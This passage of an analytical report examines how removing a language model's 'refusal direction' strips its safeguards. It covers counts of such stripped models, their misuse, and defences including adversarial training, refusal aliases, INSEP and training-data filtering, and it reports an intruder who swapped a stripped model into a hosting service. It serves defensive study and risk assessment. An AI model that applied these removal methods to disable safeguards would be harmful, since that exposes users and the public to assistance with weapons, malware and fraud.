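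Sums like these would not stop anyone who owns a computer good enough to run the model, so time and skill matter more. Fine-tuning requires suitable examples and some skill in telling whether the training has damaged the model, while removing the refusal direction requires no further training. A fair comparison would measure how long a newcomer takes with each method, including failed attempts, and not just the price per model.

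Removing the refusal direction seems to work about as well as fine-tuning, the older method. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 55 harmful requests to models that other people had altered, 12 for each method, and counted how often the models answered without a stock phrase of refusal. The fine-tuned models did so 78 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the models they came from. Models with the refusal direction removed did so 68 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for their originals. Twelve models per method is too few to show which works better, but the newer method was not obviously more thorough, which fits Nanda's guess that it became popular because it was convenient.

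### Other researchers who were close

Zou and colleagues had nearly found the refusal direction in *Representation Engineering* (2023), where they read and changed models' activations along directions for honesty, emotion, harmlessness and other concepts. In one model, they found directions that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Strengthening such a direction raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 8 percentage points.

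When the April 2024 post appeared without citing this work, Zou complained that the section on harmlessness had already shown the same thing. Zou argued that making a model refuse less was the same operation in reverse, and that knowingly omitting such closely related experiments would generally count as plagiarism or citation misconduct. The refusal researchers apologised for the omission and added a section on related work within two days. They denied that the results were the same, because the 2023 paper reported only making a model refuse more, and said they had not known about the demonstration in its code. A commenter who knew the team but had not worked on the project thought that they had handled credit poorly at first, but that the charge of duplication was wrong.

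Nina Panickssery, then publishing as Nina Rimsky, had described the other early attempt in *Red-teaming language models via activation engineering*. The method was to disturb a model's activations, for instance by subtracting a refusal direction, and look for bad behaviour. Panickssery reasoned that behaviour easily triggered this way might also appear in ordinary use. In the argument over credit, Panickssery considered the 2024 result new relative to both earlier attempts, partly because it removed refusal with much less damage and held across many models.

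Each side's position had implications that worked against its own interests. If Zou was right that the essentials had been public for six months and the post changed little, the refusal team could hardly have done much harm by publishing. But if the team had supplied the first version that worked reliably, its claim of "no new risk" is harder to accept. The evidence favours the team on originality, since several capable people had the ingredients but only one group had made them work, and Lin and colleagues credit the technique to that group. But many others were close and had public code to start from, so withholding the work probably would not have delayed the technique by more than a year or so.

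### Counting stripped models

Researchers have tried at least three times to count models whose safeguards had been removed, and the totals are easy to misread. Lin and colleagues studied Hugging Face in July 2025. The site had held more than 700,000 language models a year earlier, far too many to test, so they relied on uploaders' descriptions. They searched for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of well-known models, and found 17,104 candidates.

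Many of these descriptions don't say whether a model still has its safeguards, but they often name the model it came from or the examples its maker used. The researchers therefore mapped these relationships. They labelled 2,436 models from their descriptions, half with safeguards and half without, and trained a program to label the others partly from these relationships. The program classified 11,598 models as lacking safeguards. It was right about 99 percent of the time on labelled models held back for testing.

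The bigger problem is that Lin and colleagues counted any model without adequate safeguards, whether somebody had removed them or the model never had any. The most downloaded entry, with about 20 million downloads, is an unmodified base model from the French company Mistral. Four others in the top ten are base models from before ChatGPT. The total of 11,598 therefore overstates the number of models whose safeguards were removed, and the largest download figures are mostly for other models.

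10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has a narrower definition, under which a model counts as an original only if somebody deliberately altered its safety behaviour. It covers models published on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched for more than 50 terms, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 especially busy accounts. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 rejected 30 percent of them and divided the rest as follows:

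| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Collections of harmful training examples | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

A compressed copy stores the weights less precisely, which makes the file smaller and lets the model run on an ordinary computer. People make several copies of one original to suit different machines, so the total is more than three times the number of originals. About three-quarters of Lin and colleagues' models were also compressed copies. The copies help keep a model available, but their number doesn't measure how often people removed safeguards. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so the figure of 3,471 is uncertain.

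Sokhansanj made the third count, also by searching Hugging Face for keywords, and found 8,608 repositories by September 2025. The keywords included "roleplay", so the count may include some models whose makers had no particular interest in refusals. In a test, 20 models from the collection complied with 80 percent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19 percent for unaltered models. This suggests that many models in the collection had their safeguards removed.

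The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's figures were less than half a percent of everything on Hugging Face. Their recorded downloads came to 43 million, only slightly more than the 38 million for one popular Qwen model. Some downloads are also repeats, because someone who runs a model on a fresh machine often downloads it again.

### Growth before and after April 2024

According to Lin and colleagues, people added 42 models without safeguards to Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. The refusal direction became public about halfway between those dates, so it is tempting to give it much of the credit. But a twentyfold rise over 23 months is what steady growth of about 14 percent a month would produce:

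additions after *n* months = 42 × 1.141ⁿ

On that path, the number would have reached about 204 by April 2024, nearly five times the starting figure, before anyone had read the post. It would then have risen to 872 without the post. The paper's effect would show up only as a departure from that path.

New model releases may also explain the growth in stripped models. Sokhansanj noticed that these models multiplied after major open-weight releases, first in the summer of 2023 and again that autumn. Growth was fastest in the second half of 2024, just after the refusal direction became public, but several new models had also come out. Growth slowed in 2025, when notable releases became rarer. This fits the explanation that people strip whatever is new, by whatever method they have. 10a Labs' data can't separate the two explanations because they begin in January 2024, less than four months before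 the post on the refusal direction.

### How many models used the refusal direction

A better test is which method people used. Lin and colleagues identified 548 models made with the refusal direction, or 4.7 percent of their total. That share understates the method's use, because a compressed copy of such a model is usually counted as a compressed model. Leaving out compression, they found 1,620 models made by training or fine-tuning, 744 made by merging and 548 made with the refusal direction, with some overlap. The refusal direction then accounts for just under a fifth. Even this probably understates its popularity after April 2024, since some of the fine-tuned models were made before the technique existed. Still, fine-tuned models outnumbered those made with the refusal direction by about three to one over the whole period, which is not what one would expect if people had been unable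 to remove safeguards before the finding.

In November 2025, somebody released software that automated the technique. 10a Labs found no models made with the software in October and 132 in November, more than half of the original stripped models published that month. The average number of original stripped models published each month rose from about 89 over the previous 22 months to about 338 over the next four and a half. The number of people and groups making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

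These figures also give a rough estimate of the technique's share of 10a Labs' collection. If the software produced 54 percent of originals throughout those last months, as it did in early 2026, it accounts for about 820 of the 3,471, or 24 percent. Another 17 percent used the refusal direction, with no software named. So the share is at least two-fifths, and perhaps much more, because 21 percent of the originals give no indication of method.

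The jump in November 2025 is the best evidence that an easier method leads people to strip more models. It came suddenly, at the same time as the software, and it fits Shevlane and Dafoe's expectation that tools would bring in people who could not apply a finding themselves. People who used the software also published more models each than those who fine-tuned, 4.6 on average against 2.1. (Some of that difference may arise because people who already meant to strip many models chose the quicker tool.)

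It is weaker evidence about the effect of the decision to publish. The software appeared 19 months after the post. Zou and Panickssery had come close to the same finding in 2023, so another group would very probably have published a working version during those months, and the same software could have followed. If so, this team's decision to reveal the technique made little difference, even though the technique itself made a large one. The result would have been different only if everyone who found the refusal direction had kept it private, which is the kind of field-wide rule Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind.

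It is unclear whether the growing number of stripped models led to more use. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used a stripped model, recommended one or set one as the default. People created about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, before the automated software existed, and 10a Labs links it to services that made stripped models easier to install. One family of models appears in 30 percent of the applications, and its creator was writing about removing refusals through training in 2023, before the refusal direction was known.

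### What people do with stripped models

Evidence of how people use these models is poor because, as Michigan Public explains, the models run offline on people's own computers, where developers cannot see what anyone asks. Researchers have to rely on what people advertise or publish.

Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on models without safeguards. The most common service was sexual role-play, which 37 of them offered, while 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers class both services as malicious. Some readers would call much of the role-play ordinary use, since sexual fiction for adults is legal in many countries, though one large service has reportedly hosted scenarios involving the sexual abuse of children. The researchers also collected more than 16,000 listings from three criminal forums and found 32 about models without safeguards. Most of the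 32 advertised services, and in the rest experienced users explained to newcomers how to set up their own. By 2026, some companies were openly selling access to models with their safeguards removed, according to 10a Labs.

Studies of applications on GitHub give a less consistent picture. 10a Labs classed 411 of 1,643 applications (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that relies on the absence of safeguards. Lin and colleagues classed only 14 of 229 applications from an earlier period (6 percent) as malicious, and judged that most of the others had benign purposes. GPT-5 sorted one set and two security professionals sorted the other, using different definitions, so the difference does not necessarily mean that misuse quadrupled. Neither figure measures how many people the applications harmed.

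*Guardrails Under Test* reports that Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical assistance, linked to over 70 deaths. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the article does not attribute them to stripped models. In the organisation's pilot test, the two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests for help with terrorism. However, 15 of the 27 models tested gave at least one answer about explosives or other dangerous weapons that went beyond what a web search would find. At least 13 of those 15 still had their safeguards, so someone who wanted such help in 2026 might not have needed a stripped model.

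American politicians have nevertheless become concerned. In late April 2026, NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre, showed members of the House of Representatives models with their safeguards removed. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that it was frightening "how readily available" the material was. A demonstration like this is good evidence of what the models will do when asked, but it doesn't show how often people make such requests.

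Many people have legitimate reasons for wanting a model that refuses less. Of the applications 10a Labs found, 16 percent were cybersecurity tools and another 16 percent processed documents. Makers of other models with refusals removed promote them for coding or medical questions. Someone testing a company's defences has to make requests that sound like preparations for an attack, and a model that responds to how a request sounds will often refuse. Hugging Face had this problem with closed models after the July 2026 break-in and used an open-weight model instead. That case is a stronger argument for open weights and more accurate refusals than for removing refusals altogether.

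### More capable open-weight models

In 2024 the argument for publishing also relied on the assumption that a model stripped of its safeguards could do little harm. Nanda did not think any existing model could help terrorists make better biological weapons. That assumption was reasonable at the time, but it weakens as open-weight models improve.

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the company released its weights. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the testers gave it a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. By October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. With that lag, a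 skill that worries the developer of a closed model this winter could by next summer be in a model that anyone can download.

How much an attacker gains by removing a model's safeguards depends on how reliably the model refused before. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write code that exploits software flaws, so removing them would have helped an attacker little with that task. Removing safeguards from a model that refuses reliably would help much more, so better refusal training makes removal methods more useful to attackers, unless it also makes refusal harder to remove, as some newer training methods try to do.

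Model size limits the danger somewhat. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is far too large to run on a home computer. Most stripped models are small, and 41 percent of the repositories in 10a Labs' collection involve models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Counting stripped models also doesn't distinguish weak ones from strong ones. But a company in a permissive country could run a very large stripped model and sell access to it. Researchers have already removed refusals from a model with a trillion parameters, although the procedure is less certain to work at that size and can impair the model. Even a small stripped model may be useful when combined with a more capable one. Sokhansanj cites a team that used a stripped model to write basic ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for payment, and then improved the ransomware with a more capable model that still had its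 safeguards.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The finding probably led people to remove safeguards from more models, especially once software had made this easy. It probably had little effect on whether a determined person could get a model without safeguards. Nanda's later view was that demand for the technique was real but that such models would have existed anyway. The counts are consistent with both claims but don't prove the second.

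Measuring the effect properly would require the number of original stripped models published each month from early 2023 onwards, broken down by method. Suppose people fine-tuned 60 a month before the post. If a year later they still fine-tuned 60 a month and made another 40 with the refusal direction, the technique would seem to have added 40. If they fine-tuned only 20 and made 40 with the refusal direction, it would have replaced an older method without adding to the total. The number of refusal-direction models is 40 in both cases, so that number alone cannot show the effect. The comparison would also have to account for how many new open-weight models came out each month, since Sokhansanj's explanation for the growth depends on them.

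The time between a model's release and the first working version without safeguards would be at least as informative, because everyone else can copy that version. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that large models have lost their safeguards within days of release. The finding could have saved attackers only a few days if fine-tuners were already that fast in 2023, but it helped attackers much more if fine-tuners used to take months or ignored less popular models.

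Evidence about harm would have to come from investigators. When the police recover a suspect's computer, they could record which model was on it, whether its safeguards had been stripped, and how. Researchers could also test the effect of the automated software without police records. New stripped models appeared nearly four times as fast after November 2025, and Hugging Face has the download figures. If total downloads of stripped models hardly changed, most of the new ones probably went to people who already had something similar.

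## Whether the finding helped to build stronger safeguards

Arditi and colleagues hoped that publishing the refusal direction would lead to sturdier safety training. Several groups have since built defences on the finding, and some work well in the laboratory. The overall benefit to defenders is harder to judge. A defence that only stops people from suppressing the refusal direction protects a model against a method that the finding made popular. At best it returns the developer to the position of early 2024, when people removed safeguards by fine-tuning. Defenders gain overall only if the finding also helps them resist fine-tuning or ordinary jailbreaks.

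The results also depend on how hard the testers tried to break the defence. Someone who has downloaded a model can study its defence for as long as they like and adapt their attack, so a test with one fixed attack mostly measures protection against people who stop when their first attempt fails.

### Refusing without the direction

The earliest of these defences came within five months of the April 2024 post. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) first examined what ordinary jailbreaks do to a model's activations. The researchers tried four popular kinds, including strings of gibberish and prompts that a second model rewrites until they work, on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All four moved the activations for harmful requests roughly backwards along the refusal direction, towards those for harmless requests.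 When the researchers reset the score along the direction to its normal level for a harmful request, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. Arditi and colleagues had seen something similar, but with only one string and one small model.

The finding also suggested a way to train models. The researchers fine-tuned each model to refuse harmful requests while suppressing its refusal direction part of the time, so that training would strengthen whatever else in the network could produce a refusal. Fine-tuning shifts the direction, so they recalculated it every four steps. The training set had 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones, and 150 that only sound risky, included to discourage the model from refusing too much.

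The researchers then suppressed the direction in the finished models and gave them 400 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage that got a harmful answer, averaged over three automated judges:

| Model | Original model | After ordinary refusal training | After training with the direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53 | 51 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 70 | 21 |
| Gemma 7B | 93 | 44 | 19 |

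The original Llama-3 gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of these requests without any attack, so the training almost completely cancelled the effect of suppression in that model. The training did little harm to the models' abilities. MMLU scores fell by 0.7 points in Llama-3 and Mistral and rose by 0.4 in Gemma.

The training also made ordinary jailbreaks less effective, which is more interesting because people used those before anyone knew of the refusal direction. The success rate of gibberish strings fell from 27 to 13 percent against Llama-3 and from 61 to 12 percent against Gemma. Another training method, which doesn't use the refusal direction, did about as well, with rates of 12 and 15 percent. That method searches for a damaging change to the model's input at each step, whereas the refusal direction is a ready-made approximation to the worst change an attacker could make. Against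 ordinary jailbreaks, the finding therefore helped defenders mainly by reducing the computation that training takes, to about a tenth of what the other method needs by Yu and colleagues' count.

Some jailbreaks still worked, particularly ones that pushed the model into Italian or slang. The researchers suspect this is because they calculated the direction from instructions in standard English. They tested standard suppression and did not design a version to defeat their own training. Most of the team worked at Meta, and this is probably the Meta paper that Nanda later praised.

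*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense against "abliteration", a popular name for removing the refusal direction. Chat models tend to decline in one or two stock sentences, whatever the topic. The researchers suspected that this sameness concentrates refusal in a pattern that is easy to find and remove, and that longer, more varied refusals would spread it out.

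The researchers had GPT-4o write refusals to 4,289 harmful requests, each with a neutral overview of the topic, a clear refusal and a short ethical explanation. When someone asks how to fake an email address for a phishing attack, for example, the model explains what email spoofing is, then declines to help and explains the harm spoofing does. They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary questions and answers.

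Removing the refusal direction from the original models left them refusing only 14 to 21 percent of harmful requests. The models with the new training still refused 91 to 97 percent. Before any attack, the new training lowered their MMLU scores by about one point.

The attack did more damage to the defended models' other abilities than to those of the original models. It lowered the defended Llama-2's MMLU score by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 for the original, and made about a tenth of the defended model's answers incoherent. This fits the idea that refusal had become entangled with the model's other abilities. It also makes the attack less attractive, because removing refusal leaves a less capable model.

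Abu Shairah and colleagues adapted the attack to some extent. They calculated new candidate directions for each defended model and used whichever removed the most refusals while keeping at least 70 percent of answers coherent. However, they tried only attacks that remove one direction at a time, although other research has found several directions that can produce refusal. The largest model they tested had 7 billion parameters. The longer refusals may also annoy users who only want to know whether the model will help.

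### Making the direction hard to find

An attacker finds the refusal direction by comparing a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. Two defences from 2026 are meant to make this comparison useless.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) alters the parts of a model that normally produce the refusal signal so that they produce small random patterns instead. Other changes make later layers respond to these patterns as they would to the original signal. The patterns work like a code name, which means nothing to an eavesdropper listening for the real name.

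Truong measured refusal on a scale where higher numbers mean more refusal. The numbers are not percentages, and the results differed greatly between the two models:

| | Llama-3 8B, original | Llama-3 8B, defended | Gemma 2 9B, original | Gemma 2 9B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score before the attack | 10.03 | 10.24 | 7.12 | 7.20 |
| Refusal score after the attack | 5.69 | 7.85 | −16.01 | −1.31 |
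| MMLU (percent) | 69.1 | 68.8 | 74.1 | 69.3 |
| GSM8K arithmetic (percent) | 70.2 | 68.8 | 56.2 | 33.6 |

The defence raised the score after the attack by 2.16 points in Llama-3 and 14.70 in Gemma. Despite the larger gain, Gemma's score was still negative, and Truong acknowledges that the attack partly succeeded. Gemma also lost two-fifths of its arithmetic score, which few developers would accept in a model they wanted people to use.

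Truong recalculated the refusal direction after applying the defence, but tested only one kind of attack. Truong thinks a more sophisticated search might find the hidden signal. A developer would also have to apply the defence before first releasing a model.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried to remove the difference that the attacker measures. The team, at the bank JPMorgan Chase, trained models so that harmful and harmless requests get similar scores along the refusal direction. They measured how far apart the two groups are as follows:

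separability = (harmful average − harmless average)² ÷ (harmful variance + harmless variance)

The variance measures how widely scores in a group spread around their average. Suppose two harmful requests score 7 and 9, and two harmless ones score 2 and 4. The averages are 8 and 3, each variance is 1, and the separability is 25 ÷ 2 = 12.5. If training changes the harmful scores to 4 and 8 and the harmless scores to 3 and 7, the averages are 6 and 5, each variance is 4, and the separability is 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125. An attacker who subtracts one average from the other now gets a small difference that is hard to tell from noise.

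Training a model to treat all requests alike would also lower the separability, but the model could no longer refuse. The researchers therefore trained it to keep refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones as it originally did. At each step, they selected the requests that were still easiest to tell apart and concentrated on those.

In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the score along the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly before the defensive training, but no better than chance afterwards. A different direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the model had kept the distinction. Removing that direction from the defended model produced hardly any harmful answers. This agrees with earlier evidence that a model can recognise harm in one way and produce refusals in another.

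### Comparing the defences

Brugere and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of such defences so far. They tested INSEP and six others against five attacks, on eight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Three of the six, representation rerouting, latent adversarial training and Booster, are more general ways of hardening safety training. The other three were Truong's aliases, the training method of Yu and colleagues, and ART, which also trains a model to keep refusing after the direction is lost. Four of the attacks removed refusal from the model itself, and the fifth supplied the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

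A model that produces gibberish does no harm, so it would do very well in a test that measured only harm. To avoid this, the researchers also checked whether answers were coherent, whether they addressed the question, and how often the model refused harmless requests. They combined the results into one score:

overall score = (1 − harm) × lowest quality mark × share of original MMLU score kept

For example, INSEP's average harm on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its lowest quality mark was 0.936, because it refused some harmless requests, but it kept its full MMLU score. Its overall score was therefore (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1, or about 0.87, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model.

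These are the averages over all the models, except that the aliases have results for only seven:

| Defence | Harm (lower is better) | Overall score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| No defence | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Training with the direction suppressed | 0.59 | 0.39 |
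| Refusal aliases | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Two defences that had looked promising in their own papers did worse than no defence. The aliases reduced harm, but often by breaking the model, and only about half of Qwen2.5's answers were coherent. Training with the direction suppressed left most answers coherent, but they were more harmful on average than those of undefended models.

That second result is hard to reconcile with the large gains that Yu and colleagues reported. Brugere and colleagues retrained every defence with its published default settings, and settings that suit one model may not suit another. The method did better than no defence on three of the eight models, including one from the Mistral family, where the earlier study had also found a gain. It may well work when a developer tunes it carefully, but it can't be trusted to work on every model.

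The comparison also has an obvious weakness because the inventors of the winning defence ran it. When they tuned five of the defences on Qwen2.5, with 100 training runs for each, most improved, by up to 0.32. The best competitor then reached 0.76, while INSEP still scored 0.78 under its worst attack. INSEP therefore kept its lead on that model, but by a much smaller margin than in the table. The comparison did not include extended refusal.

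The researchers let the attacker recalculate the refusal direction on each defended model and choose where in the network to intervene. In a further test on the smallest Llama model, a wider search raised the measured harm under the worst attack to 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Retraining INSEP to cover the wider search reduced it to 0.13. The researchers did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction specifically against the finished defence, as Wollschläger and colleagues' algorithm could in principle do. Some newer open-weight models resist the original method better than others, and attackers have already adapted.

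A small side experiment in the same study produced the most important result for open-weight models. The researchers fine-tuned the smallest Llama model and its defended versions on harmful examples for only 100 steps. Harm reached 0.73 in the undefended model and 0.72 in the one with INSEP. None of the seven defences changed harm by more than 0.07, and four did slightly worse than no defence. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning is a separate threat and left it out of the main comparison.

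That is reasonable for a study of attacks on the refusal direction, but someone removing a model's safeguards can go back to fine-tuning if INSEP blocks the easier method. Doing so would still take more time and skill, so the defence might put off many casual users.

### Safety in the training data

All these defences modify a model after training, but another approach is to change what it learns during training. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes refusal harder to remove. They used six versions of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which another team had trained on different mixtures of data. One version learned from unfiltered text and another only from text that a classifier had rated safe. For other versions, that team had rewritten unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones,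 then added labels marking harmful material, conversations containing refusals, or both.

The researchers gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after suppressing its refusal direction. GPT-5 classified each answer as a refusal or not. On a small sample, its labels closely matched those of two people.

The version with safe and rewritten text refused the most harmful requests before the attack but answered many of them afterwards. Adding either the labels or the refusals made it more resistant. The version with all of these lost the fewest refusals and still refused most harmful requests. As with the longer refusals, it seems to help if a model learns about harm in several ways, so that its refusals do not all depend on one pattern.

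The study is small. It used 50 harmful requests per model, so each answer changes the result by 2 percentage points, and the researchers did not calculate margins of error. They applied the same attack to every model without adapting it.

They also counted only whether a model refused. A model that complied but had no dangerous information to give would fail this test, just as one that gave working instructions would. For someone worried about weapons, the difference between those two models is what matters. Suppressing the refusal direction makes a model willing to answer, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. The Gemma model complied when asked for a bomb, but its answer was something like a bath bomb recipe.

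O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce this kind of ignorance deliberately. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filter flagged documents that contained suspicious terms, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of these for false alarms. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, between 8 and 9 percent of the total. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

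The researchers tested the models on harmless questions about related biology to avoid working with dangerous information. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered one, with no visible loss of other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models still resisted this after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier defences, which developers add after pre-training, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

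The difference arises because ordinary safety training leaves the knowledge in the model, and a little fine-tuning can reverse that training. With a filtered model, an attacker has to find suitable texts and teach it the subject, which is possible but takes more computing power and probably some expertise. The test used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05 percent of the amount the models had learned from in training, so a well-funded group could use much more.

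A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. A method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material helped against this, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents. Theirs is one of the few studies in which the testers deliberately combined attacks to defeat the defence.

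In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering training data became more effective as models grew larger, in tests on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For filtering by document, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models did no better than guessing on two medical exams, but did about as well as unfiltered models in biology and other subjects.

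Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model must know about a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Models trained on data filtered word by word learned to refuse medical questions better than models trained on unfiltered data. A developer could therefore filter the data and also train the model to refuse, and someone who removed the refusals would be left with a model that knew little about the subject.

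Filtering also has limits. Developers need to filter early, and *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing knowledge during pre-training, notes that delaying filtering weakened its effect in Rathi and Radford's experiments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, large collections of text are expensive to filter, filters make mistakes, and filtering seems to work better for removing broad areas of knowledge than for preventing narrow kinds of behaviour. A model needs no special knowledge to write a threatening letter or a convincing fraudulent email, so filtering can do little to prevent either. It is better suited to biological and chemical weapons, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists shared filters for weapons-related training data among its priorities in that area.

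Filtering training data is the most promising of these safeguards for open-weight models, but the refusal-direction finding contributed little to it. Developers can filter data without knowing how refusal works, and the fine-tuning results of 2023 had already given them a good reason to do so. The finding at most made that reason more persuasive.

### Who gained more from open-weight models

So far, the people who strip open-weight models have gained more from the finding than the people who defend them. They have free software that works on many models, including every vulnerable one that people have already downloaded. The defences can protect only future releases, and the researchers tested them mostly on models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, while the largest open-weight models now have more than a trillion. None of these studies reports that a company has released a major model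 with one of the defences built in. Shevlane and Dafoe's condition, that defenders need both a solution and a way to deliver it, is still largely unmet.

This could change for new models. INSEP requires only a short extra round of training, and if it works on large models, developers could use it to remove much of the convenience that the refusal direction gave attackers. The number of stripped models rose after the automated software appeared, which suggests that convenience matters, so a defence might well reduce their number. People could still get stripped models, though, because fine-tuned copies would still circulate.

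Defenders would then have recovered most of what they lost. To be much better off than before the finding, they would need a refusal that also survives fine-tuning, and research on the refusal direction has not yet produced one. That research has given them a better idea of why refusal is fragile, and useful warnings about training models on short, repetitive refusals.

### Closed models

With closed models, the advantage shifts to the developer, who can use the refusal direction in training without outsiders being able to suppress it. Yu and colleagues' defence is more useful to such a developer because it also weakens prompt-based jailbreaks, and outsiders cannot undo it by altering the weights.

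Another use is monitoring. Zhao and colleagues' detector showed that a model's internal representation of harm can reveal some jailbreaks that get past its refusals. According to Rathi and Radford, companies that keep their weights private can block dangerous requests with classifiers that read either the conversation or the model's internal activity. They add that people have still found ways to jailbreak models past these defences with few resources.

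In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is good evidence that interpretability has practical uses in safety, but weaker evidence for the value of the refusal direction, because translating internal activity into text is a different technique from measuring it along one direction.

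The finding may also have helped attackers against closed models. Jailbreak strings developed on small open-weight models sometimes work on larger closed ones, and Wollschläger and colleagues showed that such strings can target a refusal direction. But attackers could already make jailbreaks like these without knowing about the direction.

The developers of closed models probably gained more from the finding than their attackers did, but the gain looks modest. The best-documented benefit is a way to train against jailbreaks with less compute, and companies seldom publish enough about their safeguards for outsiders to tell whether they use this method.

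## What a rival developer or state gains from the finding

Opponents of sharing safety findings with rivals usually fear that the findings will make the rival stronger. We can check whether that fear applies here by using the four risks of joint research that Bucknall and colleagues described. They did not rate interpretability, so applying their framework to the refusal direction is an inference, and they might have judged the case differently.

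### The four risks applied to the refusal direction

The finding does very little to advance frontier AI capabilities. Suppressing the direction left the 2024 models' scores for knowledge and arithmetic roughly unchanged. Yu and colleagues' defence comes closest to speeding up training, but it reduces the computation needed for only one kind of safety training, which is a small part of the cost of building a model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers can reuse safety work to make a system more suitable for deployment. An army might want an assistant that never declines an order, for example, but a state that builds its own model can leave out the refusal training. The paper also drew people into interpretability research, which may eventually speed up progress in capabilities, but any such effect would be slow and hard to trace to one paper.

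The finding also doesn't clearly favour one side. A public paper reaches American and Chinese engineers on the same day. Most leading Chinese developers release their weights and cannot rely on filters, so research on why refusals are fragile is more useful to them, but they also lose more when somebody turns it into software that removes refusals. RAND's warning about losing a lead of a few months hardly applies here, because the finding doesn't make anyone's model more capable. Its comparison with seatbelts is more relevant, since foreign customers might trust a Chinese model more if its refusals were hard to remove. But that would require a repair, which the 2024 paper did not provide.

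The researchers studied publicly available models with a method that anyone could repeat, so they revealed no company's secrets. A rival could infer that closed models trained in similar ways probably have refusal directions too, but would need those models' weights to use the directions directly.

Openings for harm are the most serious of the four risks. Here the harm comes from what other people can do with stripped models. Bucknall and colleagues had in mind a partner who hides a backdoor in shared software, but publishing a paper involves no shared software. Prime Intellect (2026), which runs open-weight models for customers, reported that an intruder had replaced one of its models with a stripped copy that was already public. The copy answered customers' requests for about 53 hours in November 2026. The company later tested both versions on three sets of harmful prompts. Refusals fell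 from 98 of 100 to 1, from 304 of 313 to 2, and from 198 of 240 to none. Two tests of ability showed no change, so a customer who never asked for anything harmful would have had little reason to notice.

Prime Intellect uses the popular name for removing the refusal direction but defines it loosely enough to cover other methods, so the finding may not have been involved. The incident does show that a model with its refusals removed can be used for sabotage. A business that relied on those refusals to protect its users lost that protection without changing anything itself. A state could do the same to a rival's companies, but this intruder needed only access and a file that someone else had made.

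### A map of one model's safeguards

The refusal direction is a general result about models that were already public. A developer's own research can reveal much more sensitive details about the safeguards in one unreleased model, such as which directions produce refusal and at which layers, what the monitors are designed to detect, and which jailbreaks still get past them.

Most of this would be useless to someone without the weights. A list of jailbreaks that the monitors miss is an exception, because anyone with an account could try them.

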